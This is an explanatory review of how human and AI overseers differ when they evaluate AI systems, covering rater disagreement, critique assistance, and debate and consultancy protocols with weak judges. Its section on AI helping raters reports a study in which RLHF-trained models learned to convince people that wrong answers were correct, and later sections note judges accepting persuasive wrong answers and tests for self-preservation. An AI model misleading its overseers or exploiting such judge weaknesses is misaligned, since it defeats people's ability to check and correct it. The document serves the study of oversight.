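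The disagreement rate allows a rough division of the variance in physicians' judgments. Two physicians who judged the same case disagreed about 22 percent of the time. For yes-or-no judgments, half of this rate, 0.11, is the variance among physicians on the same case. The total variance is 0.18, so about 61 percent of it is between physicians on the same case and 39 percent is between cases. Differences in strictness account for 2.4 of the 61 percentage points. The rest of the 61 points comes from physicians' reactions to particular cases and from momentary noise, which can't be separated unless some physicians judge the same case twice.

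Excluding the strictest and most lenient raters would reduce disagreement very little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

The 29.1 percent for the Bangla speakers is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 10 to more than 90 percent, because it rests on three people, whose average ratings were 2.9, 3.3 and 4.4. A further 22.9 percent came from raters' reactions to particular sentences. A conventional test found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of AI systems, but none were significant when Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample from a larger population. Leaving out one speaker at a time changed the winning system in two of the three cases.

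A rater's strictness largely cancels out when the rater compares two responses, just as differences in overseers' skill largely cancel out when every overseer works under both conditions. Raters' individual reactions to particular responses or systems don't cancel out, so they matter more than strictness in preference data. A study needs several raters per item to estimate them.

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein et al., 2026), crowd workers rated 200 conversations about films on 18 qualities. Differences between conversations accounted for 12 percent of the variance in ratings of how human the recommender seemed, and 30 percent in ratings of accuracy and satisfaction. The rest came from raters and noise. Averaging about five ratings per conversation raised reliability to 0.41 for how human the recommender seemed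 and 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction.

A simpler model without a term for raters gave a reliability of exactly zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues attribute this to differences between strict and lenient raters obscuring the signal. That explanation is doubtful, because their formula for a single rating already counts those differences as error, so the two models should give similar answers. A problem in fitting the simpler model seems more likely, and the estimates of 0.12 to 0.30 are the ones to use.

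Raters' backgrounds explain only a small part of the variation in their ratings. In *PluriHarms* (2026), demographic and psychological traits predicted 2.3 percent of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9 percent when the researchers included combinations of traits. Yet *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), in which 60 to 104 people judged each of 1,340 chatbot conversations, found strong effects of combinations such as ethnicity and gender. The two findings are compatible. If 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of an equally large group call a response unsafe, group membership explains just 1 percent of the variance. But hiring raters mainly from one group would still affect a developer's results.

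### Error or a difference in values

Kappa does not show whether overseers disagree because of error or because their values differ, so distinguishing the two requires other evidence. A developer who treats every disagreement as error will train away the minority's values, while treating them all as differences in values will preserve a lot of guesswork.

When a fact settles the matter, researchers can check it. A rater who prefers an answer with a wrong date may have overlooked the mistake, or may have noticed it and still found the answer more useful because they weigh accuracy differently. Asking separately about accuracy and overall preference would distinguish these cases, but it would not reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean kind. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that such raters can be perfectly consistent and still be measuring different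 things.

Forced-choice ratings add disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes the set of answers a rater considers reasonable from the single answer the form allows. Two people may both find two responses acceptable but pick different ones when made to choose. Letting them mark both would remove this disagreement.

Overseers sometimes disagree because the question is unclear. In the physicians' data, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a case lacked context or was ambiguously worded. When medicine had no settled answer, the odds were no higher than for clear cases. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better-specified cases would reduce disagreement, though missing information explained only about 3 percent of its variance.

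### Trained experts and the general public

Yan and colleagues compared two groups of raters on 209 pairs of responses written by a model from the Chinese company Baichuan. One group was made up of highly educated employees with several rounds of training, and the other was hired from the general public. Both groups judged whether the first response in each pair was better than, worse than or as good as the second. They gave the same verdict on 70 percent of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5 percent. On the rest, about a quarter of the pairs, one group rated the responses equal and the other preferred one of them.

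The researchers then had GPT-4 label 85 pairs, chosen mainly from those on which the experts and the outside raters had disagreed. The experts agreed with GPT-4 on 64 percent of these pairs and the outside raters on 44 percent. This 20-point gap is weaker evidence for hiring experts than it would be in a random sample. Where both groups give the same verdict, GPT-4 agrees with both or with neither, so the whole gap comes from the disputed pairs, and it would probably have been much smaller on all 209 pairs. Because the sample was not random, the 64 percent also can't be compared with the 70 percent agreement between the human groups, although the paper's main text compares them as evidence that AI labels match experts less well than outside raters do.

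A rater can agree with an AI more often without being more accurate. Suppose GPT-4 were right on 70 percent of a set of two-choice questions. A perfect rater would agree with it 70 percent of the time, while a rater who copied its answers would always agree. The experts may have been more accurate, but they may also have shared GPT-4's preference for a certain style, perhaps because both had learned from similar guidelines. To find out, researchers would need pairs of responses in which one is verifiably better.

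Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less on cases from their own specialty (p = 0.40). They had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged, so the test could easily have missed a real effect of expertise.

### How laboratories choose raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI selected contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 people through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Applicants flagged sensitive content, ranked model responses and wrote replies to delicate requests. OpenAI favoured those who agreed with its researchers' labels at least about 75 percent of the time.

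This kind of screening selects people who share the researchers' judgment, whether or not that judgment is good. It is also unclear whether the screening made the raters more alike. The selected contractors agreed with one another on about 73 percent of comparisons, while a separate group from the same vendors, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed on about 77 percent.

Later projects rely more on qualifications and supervision. *Cheems* (2025), a project to build Chinese reward models, employed 29 full-time raters with university degrees and assigned requests to them by expertise and past performance. Two people labelled each item independently and had to reach 90 percent agreement. They discussed their differences using written guidelines instead of personal judgment, and passed unresolved cases up a chain that ended with the algorithm's developers. This process should produce consistent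 labels, but they reflect the company's view. Agreement reached through discussion also does not measure how often two of these raters would agree on their own.

For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle images, Surge AI recruited experts in mathematics and 30 academic subjects at $250 an hour. Even these experts had trouble agreeing at first. Agreement improved after the researchers told them to concentrate on major errors and omissions, so part of the disagreement came from experts using slightly different criteria.

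AI models now do much of the labelling alongside people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave AI labellers almost the same guideline it gave human raters, plus up to eight labelled examples. If the guideline is wrong, the people and models following it can agree on the wrong label.

### When AI helps the rater

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Contractors who saw its criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws than those who worked without them. The criticisms also helped contractors find flaws in summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead.

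OpenAI followed this with CriticGPT, a model that reviews computer code, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). The model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The contractors helped by rejecting false criticisms, and how well a reviewer does this depends on their skill.

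The main results of both studies are averages over participants. They don't show who benefited most, which could depend on the type of error. A critic might point out 60 percent of all bugs but also invent one problem for every two programs.

| Reviewer | Bugs found alone | True criticisms accepted | False criticisms accepted | Bugs found with the critic | False alarms per 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
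| Novice | 30% | 70% | 50% | 59% | 25 |
| Expert | 80% | 95% | 10% | 91% | 5 |

With a critic's help, the novice's bug detection rises by 29 points and the expert's by 11, so researchers who counted only bugs found would conclude that critics help novices more. But the novice also rejects a lot of good code, and a reward model trained on those labels would learn to do the same. Studies of critique assistance should therefore report both missed bugs and rejected good code for each reviewer.

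The form of assistance matters too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had human raters check factual claims in AI responses. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw search results and evidence without a verdict. The researchers also combined separate human and AI ratings, using the AI's confidence to decide which to follow, and this did better than either alone. A similar method barely improved on the model in the study by Xu and colleagues, so its value evidently depends on whether the people know things the model doesn't.

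On subjective tasks, suggestions from a language model can change the judgements researchers want to measure. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Prolific workers labelled quotations with or without such suggestions. The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster, and shifted their labels towards the model's. A developer who tests the model against those labels will overestimate its performance.

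Training can also make a model better at convincing its raters that wrong answers are correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. Ordinary training on human feedback made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The model had learned to produce answers its raters would approve, without being instructed to deceive them.

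A rater's accuracy therefore depends partly on the model they are judging. Someone who passes a screening test on an early version's answers may do much worse once training has removed the mistakes that raters like them notice and kept the ones they miss. To measure how good its raters are, a laboratory would have to retest them on the newest model's answers to questions it already knows the answers to.

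## Experiments that use AI models as judges

Researchers can choose a weaker or stronger AI model as a judge, whereas they can't set a human judge's ability. They can also give several models the same transcripts, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the judges. Khan and colleagues did this with 400 questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. GPT-4-Turbo wrote all the arguments, and the judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, all far weaker than the leading models of 2026. More capable models were clearly better at judging debates, but in consultancy they did little better than weak ones.

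### How much of the gap a protocol closes

A capable model may do better under any protocol simply because it reads well, so Khan and colleagues also compared each judge with itself. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (protocol accuracy − unassisted accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unassisted accuracy)

Expert accuracy here means the same model's accuracy when it can read the whole story. GPT-4-Turbo was right 48 percent of the time alone, 75.6 percent with debate and 92.5 percent with the story. Debate therefore recovered

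(75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5 = 0.62

or 62 percent of the gap. Consultancy, with an accuracy of 54 percent, recovered 13 percent.

On the 400 questions, debate recovered about 60 percent of the gap, and its advantage over the other protocols grew with the judge's capability. The share that consultancy recovered shrank as judges became more capable, which could have happened even if they were no easier to deceive. If consultancy added 6 points for every judge, a model that reads poorly and has a gap of only 20 points would recover 30 percent of it, while GPT-4-Turbo, with a gap of 44.5 points, would recover 13 percent.

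Two judges can also recover the same share of the gap but gain different amounts of accuracy. A judge that scores 48 percent alone, 61.6 percent with debate and 70 percent with the story recovers 62 percent of the gap, as GPT-4-Turbo does. But it gains only 14 points, half as much as GPT-4-Turbo, and still gets 38 percent of the questions wrong with debate.

### Whether debate is robust to the judge's skill

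Debate beat consultancy with every judge Khan and colleagues tried, human or AI, so their conclusion that debate "is robust to variation in judge skill" holds for the ranking of the two methods. But accuracy varied with the judge, and so did the best way to run a debate. GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate for up to six. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few already decided debates raised its accuracy by about 6 points, but GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse as the researchers added examples.

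Kenton and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing debate with judges answering alone on nine kinds of task. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models of different strength judged 128 questions per task. In three tasks, as in Khan's study, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and common misconceptions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so it was at a disadvantage only if it was a weaker model.

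| Judge, weakest to strongest | Debate compared with no help, article hidden | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about equally good judges, so their order in the table is arbitrary. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could process the images used in the ninth task, where debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

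The benefit of debate therefore depended on the judge, but not in a simple way. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit from debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 could not learn anything from debaters that were copies of itself. The other two judges resemble an overseer of a stronger system, and only one of them showed a statistically significant gain when nothing was hidden from the judge. If debate made no difference, four independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value of 0.037 or lower about 14 percent of the time.

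In another comparison, the model chose which answer to defend. When it had no opponent, a setup called open consultancy, judges accepted its answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, they rejected many more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones. Whether an opponent is worth adding therefore depends on how often the stronger model is wrong. On the tasks with a hidden article, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than with an opponent.

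Kenton and colleagues also point out that developers train models mainly to answer questions, and that judging a debate is probably an unfamiliar task for the models. A model may therefore judge badly for reasons that don't apply to people.

### When the judge already knows the answer

A stronger judge may be right because it already knew the answer, without having learned anything from the debate. If one model knows 80 percent of the answers to a set of two-choice questions, another knows 20 percent, and both guess the rest, they will score about 90 and 60 percent without reading the arguments.

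This objection applies to part of the evidence in Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game and rated each model twice, once as overseer and once as opponent. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which

probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent would win 1 game in 11. The researchers then plotted these ratings against the models' general ability, as measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

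Engels and colleagues found that in debates about common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat, which they call promising for oversight. But a more capable model is more likely to recognise a misconception unaided, and the ratings are based on wins, with no adjustment for unassisted accuracy. They found a similar pattern for questions about stories, which is better evidence if the judges couldn't read the text. On a set of yes-or-no questions, neither rating changed much with ability.

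From fitted curves, "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimated a 51.7 percent chance of successful oversight through debate when the overseen model was 400 Elo points ahead of its overseer in general ability. The estimates for three other games, such as finding a backdoor in computer code, were between 9 and 14 percent. Debate's higher estimate is close to what guessing would achieve, since a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time.

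The simplest remedy is to record each judge's answer before the debate, which Carro and colleagues did for both AI and human judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debate (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent (p = 0.068). The two started at nearly the same level, so differences in prior knowledge or room for improvement don't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Their changes differ by about 12 points, with a standard error of about 4, based on a rough calculation from the p-values. This is a clear case of an interaction between overseer and protocol, but the paper presents these two judges as examples from a larger set, and the most contrasting examples tend to overstate the usual difference.

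### Judges who check and judges who summarise

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* investigates why some judges benefit from debate. In its experiments, a strong model solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The comparison condition, open consultancy, has no critic.

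The gains below are in macro-F1, the average of two scores from 0 to 100, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy, then debate |
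|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic had little or no advantage over the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism rather than checking it.

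One problem asked for a tree (a branching structure) of n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program rejected a request only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked through n = 3 and s = 3, found that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program. In a failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong answer for n = 0, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection by citing a special rule for n = 0 that the program didn't contain.

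*When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's online summary of the same experiments, reports that debate helped when the judge's capability was above a threshold. The three code pairings fit this, since only the judge with the highest solve rate gained from debate. But the critic changed along with the judge in every pairing, so a better critic could also explain the result. Giving gpt-oss-20B the transcripts written by Qwen3.5-122B would help separate the two explanations.

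An AI judge consists of a prompt as well as a model, and changing only the prompt can roughly halve the measured gain from debate. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-35B a simpler prompt, its accuracy in consultancy rose and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

### A protocol that leaves little to the judge

Another approach is to give a weak judge less to do. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two AI consultants try to settle their disagreement before the judge decides. The study used 620 expert-level questions on which one consultant started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. On their own, the judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right about 20 percent of the time. The table averages the published accuracies over the three sets of questions.

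| Consultants | Judge | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o-mini | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma-3-4B | 48.8% | 56.0% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-4o-mini | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemma-3-4B | 44.8% | 67.8% |

Overall, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with disagreement resolution, 57.0 percent when they read separate arguments from two consultants who never interacted, and 49.2 percent with debate. Choosing between the consultants' answers at random would have given 50 percent.

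The choice of judge changed accuracy by 7 and 3 points in debate, but by less than 1 point in disagreement resolution. The smaller effect is weak evidence of the robustness that Khan and colleagues hoped for, because the judges made few decisions of their own, much like the people in Recchia's second study who deferred to GPT-4. The consultants reached agreement at least 96 percent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always taking the more accurate consultant's answer would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, slightly more often than the full procedure. The paper also assumes that the consultants are generally honest, and a judge who accepts nearly every agreed answer offers little protection if they aren't.

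Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure, because it rewards blind trust in a model that is usually truthful. They propose measuring how much better the model does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

p_true is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. If the judge fully accepts whatever answer the model argues for, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

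In a small test with 100 mathematics questions, debate scored highest on this measure, and consultancy scored lower than a judge without help. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, so the test can't show whether the ranking would change with another judge.

### Why repeated runs are not different people

Kenton's study required about 5 million model calls but used only four judges, which is a small sample for studying differences between overseers. The judges were also models of different sizes rather than people. Such models differ in training and capability, whereas people also differ in beliefs, patience and trust in AI.

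A model's verdict on the same question can vary between runs because the software picks words partly at random. Khan and colleagues took the majority verdict from three runs of GPT-4-Turbo, which raised its accuracy in debates by 4 points and cut its errors by 19 percent. These figures imply that the error rate fell from about 21 to 17 percent. It would have fallen to 11 percent if the runs had made mistakes independently. Using more than three votes brought no further improvement. In Khan's human experiment, by contrast, combining votes from different people removed most of the errors. Because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, running it many times can't substitute for using many different overseers.

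### Model judges with human personas

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tried to create more varied judges by giving GPT-4o the profiles of the people in its experiment on COVID-19 claims. Each profile included the person's age, gender, education, income, religion, politics and answers to survey questions about the virus. The AI judges then assessed the same claims those people had assessed.

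| Judge | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |

The researchers conclude that judges with personas could provide more reliable oversight than people. The increase of 7.5 points over plain GPT-4o is less certain than the 448 sessions suggest, because they covered at most 121 different claims. If plain GPT-4o always gave the same verdict on a claim, its score of 69.8 percent would have a standard error of about 4 points instead of 2.

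It is also unclear why a persona should make a model more accurate. The profile may have contained hints, because the researchers had matched each person's claims to the survey questions and the profile stated the person's answers. For example, a judge could read that it did not believe hydroxychloroquine was effective, then assess a claim that the drug consistently helps patients. Comparing the two belief groups could test this explanation, since a sceptical profile could contain the opposite hint.

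An AI judge meant to simulate a person who is right 70 percent of the time should also be right about 70 percent of the time, so higher accuracy is a warning sign. The researchers measured how often each AI judge gave the same verdict as the person it was paired with. Personas raised agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 percent in consultancy but not in debate, where agreement was 67.9 percent without personas and 66.1 percent with them.

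The paper compares these rates with 50 percent, but two judges who are usually right will agree more often than that. If their mistakes were unrelated, a person and plain GPT-4o would agree on 58 percent of the claims in debate (0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302), and a person and a more accurate persona judge would agree on 61 percent. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, therefore fell from about 0.24 to between 0.12 and 0.13 when the researchers added personas.

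If the accuracy and agreement rates cover the same sessions, they also show how often the models repeated human mistakes. Plain GPT-4o was wrong on about 47 percent of the claims that people got wrong, and persona judges were wrong on about 30 percent. In debate, personas therefore raised average accuracy but made the models' mistakes less like those of the people they were supposed to represent.

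The higher agreement in consultancy is the best evidence that personas capture something about people. But any persona might raise agreement, for example by making GPT-4o more willing to believe a consultant, as many people are. Comparing each person with someone else's persona would show which explanation is right. If agreement stayed at about 65 percent, the details of the profile would be irrelevant.

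The averages also can't show whether persona judges differ from one another as much as people do. Each person judged about nine debates, so even if all were equally good judges, their measured accuracy would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Researchers could measure each AI judge's accuracy more precisely by running it on all 121 claims, but they would need many more judgments from each person to know how much accuracy should vary among the AI judges.

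Khan's experiments suggest other differences between human and AI judges. Unlike people, models were overconfident after debates, and they became less accurate when the debates included an AI judge's questions. AI judges also found Claude 2.1 a much more persuasive debater than GPT-3.5 (by 139 Elo points), but human judges got very similar results with the two. A protocol that researchers tune for AI judges may therefore work less well for people, even if both groups have the same average accuracy.

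## Whether the gains would hold for other overseers

Developers can rely on a measured gain only if it holds for the people who would do the overseeing in practice. Debate and sandwiching experiments have mostly recruited crowd workers, freelancers, vetted contractors and university debaters. Some of the people who judge the most capable models resemble these participants, but many don't.

### Who evaluates frontier models

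Contracted raters are probably the largest group of overseers. Surge AI, which supplied Bowman's participants, has more than a million labellers and subject experts and works for most of the leading laboratories, according to *Surge AI*, Contrary Research's company profile for investors.

OpenAI asks domain experts to try a model on real tasks from their work. It also uses outside organisations to run independent evaluations and review its methods.

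Staff at AI laboratories make many of the final judgments. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report published with the model, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Another Anthropic system card lists a trial of how much the model helps people with virology, attempts by experts to elicit dangerous behaviour, similar tests with a US government centre, and a survey of employees who use the model. A single safety assessment can therefore combine the judgments of at least four kinds of overseer.

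Staff also work with models before outsiders see them. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training.

A small number of outside organisations do much of the independent testing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both done in partnership with the developers. METR also receives free access to models from several AI companies. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding such work, but that observers question the testers' independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation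 Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose.

Government evaluators are a partial exception. The UK AI Security Institute received an early version of an Anthropic model in September 2025 and tested it for behaviour such as self-preservation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Its American counterpart, CAISSI, has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

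The benefit of debate to these organisations' staff depends on how many of them are skilled at evaluating arguments, know the subject or already trust the model. A developer can't learn this from the organisations' names.

### Reweighting a gain for a different mix of people

If a study reports gains separately for each group of overseers, a developer can estimate the average gain for another mix:

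expected gain = p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₖGₖ

Here G₁ is the first group's gain, p₁ is that group's share of the target population, and the shares add up to 1.

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7 points for sceptical ones. If 80 percent of the target population held mainstream beliefs, the expected gain would be 0.8 × 15.2 + 0.2 × 4.7, or 13.1 points.

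| Mainstream / sceptical | Gain over consultancy | Approximate 95% interval | Gain over judges' own first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 13.1 points | 6 to 20 | about 7 points |
| 50% / 50% | 10.0 points | 4 to 16 | about 7 points |
| 20% / 80% | 6.8 points | −1 to 14 | about 7 points |

The intervals overlap heavily because the evidence that the two groups differ is weak.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges (from 64.2 to 71.1 percent) and sceptical judges (from 62.0 to 69.0 percent). Consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge, lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised sceptical judges' accuracy by 5.0. When the consultant argued against a correct first answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5 percent of the time and sceptical judges 60.9 percent. On this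 evidence, a developer could ignore the mix of beliefs among judges when estimating how much debate improves people's own judgments, but would need to account for it when estimating the gain from replacing a lone AI adviser with debate.

Reweighting also assumes that:

- The people in each group of the study gain as much as members of the same group in the target population.
- The questions, the AI models and the comparison condition are similar to those in practice.
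- The developer knows the shares.
- The study included every kind of overseer in the target population.

The first assumption is doubtful if the groups differ in other ways. A virologist and a shop assistant may both trust vaccines, but the virologist could recognise a false claim without any debate. Dividing people by both belief and expertise would help, but it would make each group smaller and the estimate of its gain less certain.

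If a study leaves out a group, it gives no value of G for that group to use in the formula. The COVID-19 experiment, for example, left out people with mixed views. Suppose that 40 percent of a target population has mixed views and the rest is split evenly between the study's two groups. The expected gain is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4G, where G is the unknown gain for people with mixed views. If G could be anything from −5 to 20 points, the expected gain could be anything from 4 to 14. Adding more mainstream and sceptical judges would not narrow this range.

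Without data on people with mixed views, placing them halfway between the two groups is an assumption. That assumption is even harder to defend for government evaluators, who may differ from crowd workers in training, time and incentives.

### When the model is better than the overseer

Research on people working with AI covers a much wider range of participants than oversight experiments do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size.

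| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination beat the better of the two only where people were stronger than the AI.

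One experiment in the review shows how this can happen with the same interface and participant pool. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. On pictures of birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 percent. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, these figures imply that when only one of the two was right, participants chose the right side about 60 percent of the time for hotel reviews and 86 percent for birds. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69 percent of these cases for hotel reviews.

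Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. This would be a problem for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks where the AI is better than the overseer.

Later evidence mostly agrees, although Recchia and colleagues point out that the 2024 review found no overall effect when it used only studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a loss again in a largely separate set of 420 papers on generative AI. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

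The 2024 review found no significant difference between types of participant, but the 2026 review found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). Neither result isolates the effect of participant type, because crowd workers and professionals usually do different tasks.

As models improve, fewer overseers will be more accurate than the model. Suppose that overseers' unassisted accuracy averages 75 percent, with a true standard deviation of 8 points. About 60 percent of them would beat a model that is right 73 percent of the time, but only 3 percent would beat one that is right 90 percent of the time. If the pattern in the reviews holds for individuals as well as for group averages, most overseers of the stronger model would make the result worse than the model's own answer.

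Experts can be in this position too. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases. Their accuracy averaged 75 percent with ordinary resources and 82 or 85 percent with an AI system, depending on whether the clinician or the AI gave an opinion first. The AI system alone scored 90 percent, but its lead over the assisted clinicians was not significant.

These reviews don't imply that developers should do without overseers. Their comparison with the AI alone assumes that the AI's past accuracy is a guide to its future accuracy, but oversight exists because an AI might behave well in tests and badly when it matters. A more relevant measure is how often people catch the AI's errors.

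*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received written AI advice that they couldn't question. People with the advice were less accurate than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. Participants also varied nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in their own judgment. A deferential person's accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong, so a ranking of overseers made with one model may not hold with another.

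### Could a developer fix the pool?

A developer can select good judges, train them, combine their votes or hire experts, as Irving and Askell proposed in 2019. If these measures make every pool of judges about equally good, differences between the participants in experiments matter little. There is some evidence for this view, since combining six votes per question raised the accuracy of Khan's human judges from 88 percent to at least 95 percent.

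Selecting overseers with a test works only if the test measures the right ability. In their main dataset, Riedl and Weidmann measured how well 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, both alone and with a chat model. The correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34, though it was 0.64 among people who had answered more questions alone.

Suppose the average applicant would be right 75 percent of the time with AI, and a developer hires the top tenth of applicants. By Riedl and Weidmann's estimates, if the tests were perfectly accurate, selecting by ability without AI would raise accuracy with AI to between 83 and 88 percent, while selecting by ability with AI would raise it to 92 percent. Developers should therefore test applicants under the protocol they will use.

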